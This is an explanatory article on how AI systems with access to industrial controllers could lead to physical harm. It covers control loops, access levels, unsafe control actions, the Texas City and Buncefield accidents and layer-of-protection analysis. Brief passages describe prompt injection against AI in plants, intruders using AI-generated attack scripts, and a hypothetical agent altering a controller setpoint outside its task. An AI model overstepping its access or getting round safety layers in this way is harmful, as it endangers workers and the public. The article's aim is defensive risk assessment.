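# How an AI system with access to industrial controllers could cause physical harm

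## What is a programmable logic controller, and what does access to one allow?

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that reads sensors and turns equipment on, off, up or down in a repeating cycle. PLCs run pumps, valves, motors and heaters in waterworks, factories, power stations and large buildings. The car industry adopted them first, to replace panels of relays that electricians had to rewire whenever a production line changed. A PLC stores the switching rules in software, so an engineer can change what a machine does by loading a new program.

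Engineers class PLCs as operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and run physical equipment. A person or AI system that misuses OT can open a valve, for example, whereas misusing office IT lets them do things like steal or delete files. An AI system's access to industrial controllers can range from reading a plant's temperatures to rewriting the logic that regulates them.

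### The control loop

A controller can keep a household water tank three-quarters full while people draw from it. *Process Controls*, a US Department of Energy training handbook, uses a tank like this to introduce four functions: measurement, comparison, computation and correction. A sensor measures the water level. The controller compares the reading with the setpoint, the target value, and computes how far to open the supply valve to correct the difference. An actuator, the device that turns the controller's signal into physical action, moves the valve. The sensor then measures the new level, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call the thing being controlled, here the water in the tank, the process.

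People can do the same job by hand. A teaching picture from MIT OpenCourseWare shows one worker standing on a large tank with a dipstick and another on the ground at the feed valve. When the tank is nearly full, the first worker tells the second to start closing the valve. The dipstick is the sensor and the worker at the valve is the actuator. A PLC replaces the judgement that the tank is nearly full and it is time to start closing the valve.

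Feedback is information that returns from the process to the controller, and some equipment runs without it. The Department of Energy gives the example of a pump that adds chemicals to water at a rate chosen by an operator. If the water chemistry changes, the pump continues at the same rate until someone adjusts it.

A feedback loop corrects for disturbances, but it depends on two numbers being right, the measurement and the setpoint. If the setpoint is above the rim of the tank, the loop will keep filling the tank until it overflows, correcting for every disturbance along the way. A sensor stuck at "half full" has much the same effect.

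Industrial control loops have cycle times ranging from milliseconds to minutes, and people may be unable to meet such timing reliably, according to the 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* from NIST, the US standards institute. So the operator usually stays outside the loop, choosing the setpoint and watching the result, but must be ready to take over by hand if the automatic control fails. Plants also nest their loops, so that one loop calculates the setpoint for another. An outer loop might work out how much water the house will need tomorrow, and an inner loop would then hold the tank at that level. Changing one number in an outer loop can therefore affect several pieces of equipment controlled by inner loops.

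### Where the PLC sits in a plant

Industrial engineers commonly describe a plant's computers with the Purdue Model, a set of levels from the physical equipment up to the business offices. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the American and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven partner agencies, maps current and potential uses of AI onto these levels. The table below adds the water tank as an illustration.

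| Level | What is there | In the tank example | AI uses the agencies list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, actuators and other field devices | The level sensor and the supply valve | Source of data for training predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers, including PLCs | The PLC that compares the level with the setpoint | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or help maintain a known safe state |
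| 2 | Supervision of one process or line | The operator display | Early signs of equipment trouble, with alerts to operators |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Months of stored level readings | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Office and business networks | Billing and planning | Language models and AI agents for business work; analysis of exported plant data |

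Plant staff use the operator display to see the state of the process and give commands, such as a new setpoint. Engineers use the engineering computer to write the PLC's program and load it. Some displays also let staff adjust the controller's parameters, but the display is mostly for running the plant as designed, while the engineering computer is for changing the design. Some small installations have neither a central server nor an operator display. NIST describes the PLC in these installations as running its loops with minimal human involvement.

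NIST recommends a buffer zone with firewalls between the plant network and the office network above it, so that no traffic passes directly between the two, and separate logins for each. In practice, the separation is looser. Many modern control systems connect to the company network so that managers can see production figures, and remote field sites often have a connection that lets staff diagnose and repair equipment from a distance. Whether controllers are isolated from the internet varies between plants and can change over time, so it has to be checked at each plant.

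Hazardous plants add a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and actuators that brings the process to a safe state when a limit is passed. If the tank were hazardous, this system would have its own level sensor and its own shut-off valve, and it would close the valve at a fixed level whatever the PLC was doing. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) defines the independence this requires as the ability to act without depending on other protective measures, control systems or shared utilities such as power. HSE also expects companies to treat a failure of the ordinary control system as a possible cause of an accident, and not to count that system as protection against that accident.

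*Integrated and Separate* (2017), guidance from an industry body called the 61508 Association, gives five reasons for keeping the control and safety systems apart. A shared fault could disable both. Engineers change the control system far more often than the safety system, and separation lets them do so without disturbing the safety system. A separate safety system is also easier to test and validate, easier to protect from unauthorised changes, and less work to analyse.

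The degree of separation varies, though. At one end of the range the Association describes, the safety system has no data connection to the control system. In the middle, the two share a network or an engineering computer. At the other end, one logic unit runs both. The Association found that networked designs were increasingly common in 2017 and single-unit designs were still few, and it judged that cyber risk rises with integration. How separate the safety system is should be among the first facts established for any claim about AI and physical harm. If it is fully separate, an AI system with full control of the PLC still cannot control the shut-off valve.

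### Four levels of access

HSE sorts the remote connections that outside specialists use to diagnose plant faults into three types: passive connections only monitor, active ones can perform an operator's functions, and interactive ones allow software changes. Classifying an AI system's access requires a fourth category, because the system can also influence a plant by advising the people who run it. The four levels of access are then reading data, advising an operator, changing a setpoint within limits, and changing the controller's program.

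An AI system that only reads data cannot move an actuator. It might forecast when the tank's pump will wear out, and a bad forecast costs money. But read access can also give an intruder knowledge they would otherwise lack of how a process behaves. *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports findings by Dragos, an industrial security company, that several state-aligned groups spent 2025 collecting configuration and alarm files from industrial sites. Dragos believes that intruders with these files no longer need to guess how a process will respond. CISA and ASD's ACSC accordingly list logic diagrams, network diagrams and safety-related information among the data that plants should protect first.

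HSE asks plants to consider whether a restricted data connection could operate outside its restriction when something goes wrong. A fault or a changed permission can undo a "read-only" restriction set in software. The restriction is harder to undo if equipment physically limits data to one direction. CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out and the AI system has no persistent access to the plant.

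An AI system's advice can lead to harm because a person may act on it. Suppose the system recommends raising the tank's level and the operator types in the new number. The operator can refuse, and the advice takes effect no faster than a person can read and type. Both protect against bad advice, but they weaken with use. The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may miss whatever the AI misses and lose the skill of running equipment by hand. They also warn that language models can make up plausible but false answers, and conclude that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

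Write access, which begins at the next level, is permission to change a controller's settings, program or outputs, as opposed to reading its data. An AI system that can change a setpoint within limits acts on the process without a person in between. If the plant lets it set a tank's level anywhere between half full and nine-tenths full, the worst result is a poorly chosen level rather than a flood, provided the limits suit the equipment and apply to every value that reaches the controller. For this reason, a secure-coding list for PLC programmers, reproduced in Dark Reading's *New Top 20 Secure-Coding List Positions PLCs as Plant 'Bodyguards'*, calls for range checks in the PLC as well as at the operator display.

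Even a value within its limits can cause problems if the change is too fast or comes at the wrong time. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) describes a setpoint that moves faster than the process can absorb and sets off an unplanned shutdown. As an example of bad timing, filling a tank to nine-tenths is sensible on most days but dangerous when somebody is inside cleaning it. An operator would probably know about the cleaning, while an AI system would have that information only if somebody had provided it. The agencies caution that where AI directly influences control, "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them".

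Anyone who can replace the PLC's program can remove the rules it contains, deliberately or by mistake. These may include the half-to-nine-tenths limit, the order in which pumps start and the high-level alarm. If the operator display also depends on data from that PLC, staff can no longer rely on it to see what the process is doing. Intruders have already gained this level of access. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Advisory on AI-Generated Attacks on Siemens PLCs* recounts an earlier warning from US agencies, in April 2026, about unauthorised changes to controllers' project files and to the data on plant displays. After a bad program change, the only remaining protections are those that do not depend on the PLC, such as a separate safety system, an overflow pipe or a person operating a manual valve. Many controllers also have a physical key switch, which NIST advises leaving in the "Run" position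 except while an engineer is actively programming.

These levels rank possible harm only within a given process. Full control of an ornamental fountain is less worrying than a modest setpoint change on a vessel of reacting chemicals, so readers learn little from "the AI had write access" unless they also know which process the controller runs.

### Three ways an AI system comes to have access

The most ordinary way for an AI system to get access to a controller is for the owner to grant it. For example, a water company might buy a cloud service that cuts pumping costs and let it adjust setpoints. HSE guidance, written while parts of the main functional-safety standard were still in draft, described expert systems as normally a support tool for operators and called their use for direct process control "novel", but it has since become less so. Help Net Security reports that in a 2026 survey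 of industrial organisations by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, 26% of the operational AI deployments could write back to control systems, and another 26% of respondents were unsure whether theirs could.

This uncertainty arises because such a system typically involves an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor, and SANS found that no single party documents whether the combination can send commands. Equipment makers also build AI into devices, some of which need an internet connection to work, so an owner may have granted access by buying a replacement part. In principle, this is still the easiest situation to control, because the owner can choose the level of access, write it into the contract and switch the feature off.

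In another situation, a human intruder has the access and AI helps them get it. The AI system may have no connection to the plant and may only have written a tool that the intruder runs. ITPro, in *'An evolution in threat actor capabilities'*, reported an advisory from the US National Security Agency, the FBI and others about intruders who used AI-generated scripts against controllers exposed to the internet. In CISA's view, AI greatly reduces the time, effort and expertise such work takes. ExecutiveGov described the activity as reconnaissance and the building of attack capability, and the agencies named equipment damage and safety incidents as possible consequences. In this situation the intent is the intruder's, and the level of access is whatever the intruder obtains.

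In the remaining situation, an AI agent (an AI system that uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps) has access to a controller that was never part of its task. For example, a company might ask an agent to reconcile maintenance records across a site. If one of the agent's logins also works on the plant network, the agent might change a value in a controller to match a spreadsheet. No outsider is involved, and because nobody decided to give the agent write access, nobody set limits on that access or thought to monitor it. CISA and ASD's ACSC place agents and language models mainly on the office levels of the plant, so the main safeguard in this scenario is the barrier between the office and plant networks.

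The three situations can overlap. One risk of AI in OT that the agencies list is prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that an AI system reads and the system follows them. If this happens to an AI system the owner installed, the system acts on an intruder's intent with access the owner granted. The PLC responds to the resulting command as it would to any other. Partly for this reason, the agencies want plants to log AI systems under identities separate from any human or machine account. Otherwise, an engineer who finds a changed setpoint may have no way to tell whether a colleague, an intruder or an agent changed it.

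## How does a wrong command turn into damage or injury?

A changed setpoint does no harm by itself, whoever changed it. To injure someone, the command has to move an actuator, the actuator has to push the process into a dangerous state, the process has to release energy or material, and a person has to be exposed to the release. Preventing any one of these steps prevents the injury.

### From the command to the person

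Suppose the household tank from the previous section stands in an attic above a bedroom, and its PLC receives a command to open the supply valve when the tank is already full. No water flows if the valve is stuck shut or someone has closed the manual valve on the same pipe. If water flows, the level rises only if it comes in faster than the household uses it. The tank then overflows into the house only if the overflow pipe is blocked or too narrow. A flood damages the house even if nobody is home, but it can injure someone only if they are there, for example asleep in the bedroom when the ceiling comes down.

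The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to a method for finding dangers in a design, distinguishes a hazard from a loss. A loss is anything the people concerned find unacceptable, such as a death, an injury or a polluted river. A hazard is a state of the system that would lead to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions. In the handbook's example, a chemical plant's release of toxic material is a hazard even if the weather keeps the material away from people. The plant's engineers can control the release but not the wind, so safety engineering concentrates on preventing the hazard. News reports often blur the distinction. A report that intruders opened a valve describes an actuator, and a report that a tank overflowed describes a release, but neither establishes that anyone was in danger.

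Harm can also occur without a wrong command. Leveson and Thomas describe cases where the controller sends the right command but the actuator doesn't respond or responds too slowly, and cases where the actuator moves without a command. A valve that sticks open floods the attic just as badly as a malicious command would, so a flood is weak evidence of a wrong command until someone has checked the valve.

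### Four kinds of unsafe control action

Leveson and Thomas sort what a controller can do wrong into four kinds of "unsafe control action", which include failing to send a needed command. They consider the list provably complete.

| Unsafe control action | In the tank example | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| A needed action is missing | The tank is nearly empty and the PLC does not open the supply valve | The house runs out of water |
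| A harmful action is given | The PLC opens the supply valve while somebody is inside cleaning the tank | The incoming water endangers that person |
| An action comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The PLC starts the pump that draws from the tank before letting any water in | The pump runs dry and may be ruined |
| An action stops too soon or lasts too long | The PLC starts filling at the right moment but keeps the valve open once the tank is full | The tank overflows |

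The PLC opens the supply valve every day, and doing so is unsafe only in certain situations. Leveson and Thomas point out that engineers would never have included a command in the design if it were always unsafe. Range checks therefore cannot catch every unsafe command, since filling the tank is within limits even while somebody is cleaning it.

The right kind of action can cause harm if its amount or direction is wrong, such as opening a valve fully when the tank needs only a trickle. A missing action can also cause harm, and it is easy to overlook because there is no suspicious command to find afterwards. An intruder who blocks a PLC's messages can prevent a needed action, and so can a broken cable.

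The last kind applies only to actions that have a duration. The overflow in the table is an example if the supply valve stays open only while the PLC sends a signal, because the signal lasted too long. If the PLC instead sends separate commands to open and close the valve, the same overflow comes from a "close" command that arrived too late. An analyst would find the same danger under either classification.

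The method is meant to find the worst case. Leveson and Thomas list an unsafe action even when a safeguard already exists to deal with it, because the safeguard might not work. This suits designers, who want to find everything they should prevent, but the length of the list doesn't show how probable harm is. An analyst who finds forty unsafe commands that an AI agent could send to a PLC still has to work out how likely each one is to hurt someone.

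### Wrong information on the operator display

People can also cause an accident by responding sensibly to false information. If the display shows the tank half full when the water is at the brim, an operator who keeps filling it will seem to everyone in the control room to be doing the right thing.

Leveson and Thomas call a controller's picture of the process its "process model", whether the controller is a person or software. The model can be wrong because the incoming information is false, late, or missing because nobody installed a sensor to collect it, or because the controller misreads or ignores correct information. To cover deliberate attacks, they also ask whether an adversary could have forged, altered or blocked the information.

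NASA's Mars Polar Lander was lost even though its sensors and software both worked as designed. The software was supposed to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors were known to produce false signals when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements did not mention this, and the software shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

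False information needs separate treatment from the four unsafe actions because it can both prompt a wrong command and hide the effects of one. Somebody who opens the supply valve by mistake would normally see the level rise and close the valve. If the display is wrong, the valve stays open until water comes through the ceiling. A second check on the tank, such as an AI system, would help only if it used a separate measurement rather than the same faulty sensor.

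### The Texas City refinery explosion

On 23 March 2005, explosions and fires at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. The accident is a useful example because investigators traced the whole chain of events from a closed valve to the deaths, although it involved neither an attack nor AI. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted 370 interviews for its final report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

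Workers were restarting part of the refinery after a month of maintenance. For over three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot (52-metre) tower without letting any out. The outlet was closed because the operator at the control board believed he had been told not to send the tower's heavier product to storage. His colleagues believed the instruction concerned the lighter product.

The instruments did not show the mistake. The level sensor covered only the bottom nine feet of the tower, and as the tower filled, the display showed the level gently falling. The operator expected this, because the level usually dropped as the tower warmed up. Sixteen minutes before the explosion, the display showed about 8 feet of liquid, while the true level was 158 feet. Another instrument wrongly indicated that some liquid was leaving. The flow into the unit and the flow out of it appeared on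 different screens, and the system did not calculate the difference.

The other ways to detect a high level also failed. One alarm had been on since the early hours, but crews routinely filled the tower past that point during a startup, so the alarm didn't indicate anything unusual. A separate backup alarm never sounded. The sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, had been unusable for several years. The tower also had no automatic shutdown for a high level.

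When the tower overflowed, the pressure opened its relief valves, and the liquid ran into a disposal drum that was too small to hold it. The drum's stack led to the open air instead of to a flare, which would have burned off the vapour safely. Liquid shot out of the stack, evaporated as it fell and formed a flammable cloud. A pickup truck idling about 25 feet from the drum most likely ignited the cloud. All 15 people killed were contractors working in or near office trailers. Autopsies found that they died of blunt force injuries, probably from being struck by parts of the trailers.

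For the accident to kill as it did, liquid had to go in without coming out, the level reading had to be wrong, the backup alarm had to stay silent, and the crew had to miss the imbalance between flows shown on two screens. There also had to be no automatic shutdown and no flare, the cloud had to ignite, and people had to be in the trailers. Earlier events at the refinery had met some of these conditions but not all. In 15 of the last 19 startups, counting the fatal one, the liquid rose above the range of the level sensor. CSB also found eight serious incidents involving the same disposal system between 1994 and 2004. Two led to fires, and in the other six a flammable cloud formed at or near ground level but did not ignite.

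Several of these conditions had the same origin, so their probabilities shouldn't be multiplied as if they were independent. Supervisors knew the level sensor was faulty but decided that the maintenance schedule left too little time to repair it. A supervisor also cut short the technicians' alarm tests because the startup had already begun. The operator at the board was running three units, one of them in startup, and had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. The CSB traced much of this to years of cost-cutting and to safety failings at every level of the company.

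Leveson and Thomas make the same objection to traditional methods that give each event in a chain a probability and combine them. The calculation relies on the events being largely independent, and on people and software failing at random, which they do not. In a well-maintained plant, many other things would have to go wrong before a bad command from an intruder or an AI agent caused harm, but in a plant like Texas City most of them already had, so the command might be enough to cause an accident.

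Overfilling is a common cause of industrial accidents. Overflow was the second leading cause in an HSE analysis of 718 escapes of material, cited by CSB. The explosion at Buncefield, an English fuel depot discussed in the next section, also started with an overfilled tank. CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* lists 25 of the agency's 26 safety recommendations after Texas City as successfully closed.

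### What makes the outcome worse

A PLC only sends a signal. The energy that does the damage is already in the process, as pressure, heat, height, motion or chemical reactivity, and the amount of energy limits how bad the result can be. An attic tank can bring down a ceiling. The Texas City tower could hold about 155,000 gallons of flammable liquid. Only about 7,600 gallons, a twentieth of that, escaped from the top of the stack before the relief valves closed, but the resulting fire burned an area of about 200,000 square feet. A vessel can be dangerous even if its contents are neither flammable nor toxic. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a pressurised tank that corrodes until it bursts and throws out metal fragments.

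Speed matters too, but only relative to how quickly people can notice a problem and act on it. Even a slow process gives people time to intervene only once they know something is wrong. At Texas City, the tower took more than three hours to fill, which would have been ample time to act if anyone had known about the problem. The explosion came about six minutes after the first relief valve opened. When operators heard over the radio that the drum was overflowing, they started shutting off the fuel to the tower's furnace within about 15 seconds. The fuel valve closed five seconds before the explosion, and nobody had time to sound the emergency alarm.

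A process can also continue towards an accident after somebody has given the right command. The Texas City operator became worried about the lack of outflow and began opening the outlet more than half an hour before the explosion. By the time the tower overflowed, liquid was leaving faster than it was coming in, but the contents were still heating up and expanding. When a process responds this slowly, an attacker also gains less from acting fast. An AI system might send a command in a thousandth of a second, but the tower would fill no faster. The system's speed matters more for equipment that can change state in seconds, where a person might have no chance to respond.

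Whether an accident kills anyone may depend on whether people are nearby. The trailers, some as close as 121 feet from the drum, were there to support maintenance on a different unit, and the refinery had chosen the spot mainly for convenience. Twelve of the 20 people inside one trailer died. None of the contractors in the area was essential to the startup. BP's startup review required managers to confirm that nonessential people had left, but nobody carried out the review. If the trailers had been empty, the explosion would still have wrecked the unit and injured others, but it might have killed no one.

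The danger can also rise at the same time as the number of people present. CSB cites an estimate by the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, that accidents and releases happen five times more often during startup than during normal operation. Startups often follow maintenance, which brings in extra workers. About 800 contractors were at Texas City to support maintenance work on the day of the explosion. A wrong command could therefore do much more harm in one week than in another, even if the PLC and the AI system's access to it stayed the same.

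### Harm from lost services

A wrong command can also harm people indirectly, by cutting off a service they need. If it keeps the supply valve shut and the tank runs empty, the household has no water, and the harm depends on what the people there needed it for. Most families could manage for an afternoon with bottled water, but someone treating a patient at home might not manage for an hour. Leveson and Thomas count the loss of a service, such as power generation, as a loss in its own right, alongside death and injury.

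The same reasoning applies to heating and refrigeration. A heating plant may shut down without endangering its staff, but leave the buildings it serves to grow cold. If a cold store stops working, food or medicines may spoil, and people who eat the food or go without the medicines may fall ill. The attack on refrigeration in France, described in the section on past attacks, posed this kind of risk.

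When the harm would come from losing a service, people usually have more chances to prevent it. Engineers can restart the plant, a water company can send tankers, and a shop can move its stock or throw it away. These responses take time, but people often have enough to act. A building cools over hours, whereas the explosion at Texas City came six minutes after the first relief valve opened. But an outage may affect people many miles from the plant, and far more of them than could stand near a tower. The severity depends on how long the outage lasts, who relies on the service and whether they have a substitute.

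A trip (an automatic shutdown to a safe state) normally protects the people near a vessel of flammable liquid, but in a cold spell it causes an outage for customers. An intruder or a faulty AI system could therefore harm customers by making the plant shut down as designed, without defeating any protection. The resulting injuries would also be harder to count. CSB could name the trailer where each group of victims had been sitting, but an elderly tenant who falls ill in an unheated flat may never appear in the plant's accident records.

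## What stops a wrong command before anyone is hurt?

Plants that handle dangerous materials put several safeguards between a wrong command and an injured person. Engineers call them layers of protection, because each should still work when the ones before it have failed. In an imaginary plant, for example, steam heats a liquid in a closed vessel, and a PLC opens and closes the steam valve. If the PLC lets in too much steam, the pressure rises until the vessel bursts.

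### From the controller to the fire brigade

The first layer of protection is the range checks in the PLC's program, which can reject a temperature setpoint that is too high for the liquid. In Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026), Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS survey report on AI in OT, recommends checking AI-generated setpoints against the equipment's specifications, as control systems already do with operators' entries. These checks catch typing errors and many software errors. But they don't help once someone has replaced the program, and they may not work if the PLC is faulty.

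If the pressure rises anyway, an alarm sounds and an operator shuts off the steam by hand. This works only if the alarm goes off and somebody notices it, understands it and acts in time. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, write that most companies they deal with accept the need to test their instruments but have no programme for testing how staff respond to critical alarms. Bridges and Dowell helped devise layer of protection analysis (LOPA), the method this section later uses in its calculation for the steam-heated vessel.

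If nobody acts on the alarm, the safety instrumented system shuts the vessel down at a fixed pressure, using its own sensor and its own valve on the steam pipe.

The next safeguard is a relief valve, which a spring holds shut until the pressure in the vessel pushes it open and the excess escapes. The valve works without software, electricity or an operator, and nobody can send it a command over a network. It does need somewhere safe to discharge, which the relief valves at Texas City did not have.

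If the contents escape, a bund (a wall around the tank or vessel) may hold the liquid, and drains and catchment basins may collect whatever gets past it. A wall does little to hold back a gas, and Bridges and colleagues do not count a bund as protection when a flammable liquid escapes above its boiling point.

The last layer is emergency response, which includes warning people, moving them away and fighting any fire. By this stage the accident has happened, so the response can only reduce the harm.

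### What makes a layer independent

A plant with many safeguards may have much less protection than it appears to, because one fault can disable several of them. *LOPA*, a short guide from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), counts a safeguard as a protection layer only if it prevents the accident when it works as designed and is independent of both the event that started the trouble and the parts of the other layers. Such a safeguard, called an independent protection layer, works even if the controller and every other safeguard have failed.

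Bridges and colleagues count two control loops in the same plant as independent only if each has its own sensors, processor, input and output circuit cards, and valve or other final device. The loops may share only the backplane, the board that the cards plug into. Some companies have tried to get a better score by counting one safety system with two sensors and two valves as two systems. Bridges and colleagues reject this because both halves depend on the same logic unit.

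Sharing a sensor is the simplest way to lose independence. If the PLC and the alarm both read the same pressure gauge and the gauge sticks, the PLC keeps heating and the alarm stays silent. Sharing a computer can be worse, because a crash or a bad program change may disable the control loop, its limits and the alarm together.

The effect of a shared network is harder to judge. Two computers on it can be independent in the ordinary engineering sense, because a worn-out part in one does not make the other fail. But an intruder on the network, or an AI agent with a login that works across it, may be able to reach both. A plant with one of the networked designs that the 61508 Association described in 2017 may therefore be well protected against breakdowns but less so against misuse.

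People can also be a shared component. Bridges and colleagues let an analyst count each work group, such as one shift of operators, as a safeguard only once in any accident scenario. A colleague on the same shift who double-checks the operator therefore doesn't count as another safeguard. By the same reasoning, an operator who asks an AI system what an alarm means is not independent of that system. If the system also chose the setpoint that triggered the alarm, the analyst should not count the operator as a separate safeguard.

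### A worked example

LOPA uses these rules to estimate how often an accident will happen. An analyst picks one way the accident could start, estimates how often that occurs, and multiplies that frequency by the chance that each layer fails. The result is meant to be accurate only to within about a factor of ten.

Suppose the control system of the steam-heated vessel fails and overheats the liquid once in ten years. The operator misses 1 alarm in 10, the safety instrumented system fails 1 time in 100, and the relief valve fails 1 time in 100. The expected frequency is then:

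0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 per year

This is one accident per million years for each vessel, so a company with 10,000 such vessels would expect one per century. Whether the risk is acceptable depends on how many people the accident could kill. Under HSE's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), one accident per million years is broadly acceptable for a scenario that would kill one person. For a scenario that would kill between 11 and 50, it is tolerable only if the company has already reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

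The calculation excludes the limits in the PLC's program because the control system is what failed. It also excludes containment and emergency response because they act only after the vessel has burst.

Claims about AI often assume that an intruder or an AI agent has already sent the wrong command. A starting frequency such as "once in ten years" then no longer applies, and the risk is the chance that the remaining layers of protection fail. That chance depends on how many of them rely on the controller that received the command.

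| What depends on the controller | Layers that still count | Accidents from ordinary control failures | Chance of an accident once a wrong command has been given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | Alarm and operator, safety system, relief valve | One per million years | 1 in 100,000 |
| The alarm | Safety system, relief valve | One per 100,000 years | 1 in 10,000 |
| The alarm and the safety function | Relief valve | One per 1,000 years | 1 in 100 |

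An accident is a thousand times more likely with the design in the bottom row than with the one in the top row, even though the vessel has an alarm, a safety function and a relief valve in all three designs. A visitor might not notice any difference between them.

The individual failure rates are uncertain too. The first LOPA textbook, published in 2001, gave 1 in 1,000 as an example figure for a relief valve. Bridges and colleagues report that a committee later concluded from industry data that 1 in 100 was more likely. Several companies also found that mistakes in maintaining the surrounding pipework were a significant, and sometimes the main, cause of failure. For relief valves with that kind of pipework, the committee settled on 1 in 10 until a site could prove it did better. Using that figure in the bottom row would raise the chance of an accident from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10.

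Other errors make the risk look greater than it is. Manufacturers test pressure vessels well above the pressure at which the relief valve should open, so a vessel that an analyst assumes will burst may survive or only leak. In the experience of Bridges and colleagues, companies have tended to overestimate risk and buy safety systems they did not need.

Bridges and colleagues advise against lowering the estimate further by assuming that nobody will be near the vessel, because such assumptions have usually proved wrong in actual catastrophes. In one incident, a fault at shift change brought operators, mechanics, foremen and engineers from two shifts to investigate. An alarm can also bring people to the equipment if the correct response is to go and look at it.

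### Why the figures are optimistic against deliberate interference

Primatech's *Layers of Protection Analysis* explains that LOPA assumes the events are independent of one another. The events at Texas City were not independent, but the assumption is often fair for breakdowns in a well-maintained plant. For example, corrosion in a relief valve is unrelated to whether an operator is tired. The failure rates also average over good days and bad ones, because breakdowns are not timed to happen at a bad moment.

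Neither assumption holds for an intruder who wants to cause an accident. They can choose when to act, may have studied the process, and may interfere with more than one layer, so that the failures have a common cause. The "once in ten years" figure also has no meaning here, because attacks don't recur at a known rate. An intruder can also target a safety system itself, as the Triton malware described in the next section did.

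The chances of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 therefore apply to a wrong command from someone who does nothing to defeat the other layers. For a capable intruder, they are closer to minimum estimates. LOPA can't supply a better number. When layers are not independent, Bridges and colleagues require event trees or fault trees, which trace how one cause can lead to several failures. Even these methods would need an estimate of what the intruder knows and intends, which equipment failure records don't contain.

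The relief valve's figure should be the most reliable, because a spring operates the valve and an intruder can't control it through a network, but the figure still depends on how well the valve is maintained. A 1 in 100 chance of an accident is also less reassuring if an intruder can send the same command to many vessels. For 100 vessels like the one in the bottom row, the expected number of accidents would be one.

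An AI agent that sends a wrong command by mistake falls somewhere between a breakdown and an attack. It isn't trying to get past the other layers, so the figures are a better guide than they are for an intruder. But if the agent can change both alarm settings and setpoints, one wrong assumption about the vessel could lead it to set both incorrectly.

### The Buncefield explosion

Failure rates also mean little unless somebody keeps each layer in working order. On 11 December 2005, an overfilled tank caused an explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hemel Hempstead, England. Neither an attack nor AI was involved. HSE and the Environment Agency, which jointly regulated major hazards as the COMAH Competent Authority, published the official account, *Buncefield*, after the criminal trials ended.

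Tank 912 had been filling with petrol from a pipeline since the previous evening. A gauge showed the level in the control room, and three alarms were set at successively higher levels. An independent switch above them was supposed to sound a final alarm and close the pipeline valves automatically.

At 3:05 in the morning the gauge on Tank 912 stuck. All three alarms depended on it, so none sounded. The supervisors normally relied on the alarms to tell them that a tank was nearly full. They had one screen for the gauging system, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of four others. The independent switch also failed, and at about 5:37 petrol began to spill from the tank's roof.

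More than 250,000 litres escaped, and a cloud of vapour spread to about 360 metres across. Tanker drivers and members of the public noticed it and warned the staff, who pressed the fire alarm at 6:01. The alarm started the firefighting water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. Over 40 people were hurt but nobody died. The investigators thought the toll might have been worse if the explosion had not come early on a Sunday, when the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet. The fire engulfed more than 20 tanks and burned for five days.

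Most of the protection had failed long before that night. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it themselves without recording a fault, and the maintenance contractor never properly established the cause. The independent switch, fitted in July 2004, needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. The supplier had not made this clear, and the installers left the padlock off, apparently thinking it was only there to prevent tampering. The control room screen also had an emergency stop button for the tank valves, but nobody had ever connected it, and some supervisors did not know this.

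Containment failed as well. The bunds leaked at their joints and where pipes passed through the walls, and fuel and firefighting foam got into the groundwater. Staff had seen some of the joints leaking before the accident, but the company had not investigated why.

The switch was independent of the gauge, and the two failed for different technical reasons, but the same management had let both faults persist. The COMAH Competent Authority found poor fault logging, overworked supervisors and too little engineering support from head office. Independent auditors had visited the site, but they checked only whether safety systems were in place, not whether they worked. A standard failure rate would have been far too low for this switch, because a switch in that condition fails every time. The switch would also have failed to protect against a wrong command from an intruder or an AI agent.

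Bridges and colleagues say that a company should give no credit to a layer it does not maintain. They also want companies to report and investigate every failed layer they find as a near miss. The sticking gauge alone could have led to 14 such reports. Bridges and colleagues estimate that industry should report between 20 and 100 near misses for each accident, but it reports about two.

Before Buncefield, analysts would also have misjudged the likely consequences of an overflowing petrol tank. According to HSE, they would have expected a fire that killed one person at worst. Few would have expected a massive explosion, because engineers believed that petrol did not easily explode in the open. A LOPA study done at the time might therefore have concluded that the protections now considered necessary were excessive.

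The Construction Index's *Buncefield safety failings identified* (2011) puts the economic cost of the Buncefield incident at £894 million. Five companies paid a total of £9.5 million in fines and costs, according to the Environment Agency's *Buncefield 20 years since the incident that changed how we regulate* (2025). HSE's 2009 standards made fully automatic overfill protection the benchmark for large petrol tanks, so stopping the flow no longer depends on somebody answering an alarm. The benchmark reliability is safety integrity level 1, which still allows a system to fail up to 1 time in 10.

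### Running the plant by hand

After an intrusion or a serious software fault, staff may be unable to trust the PLC. If they can run the process by hand, they may be able to keep it safe without the outage a shutdown would cause.

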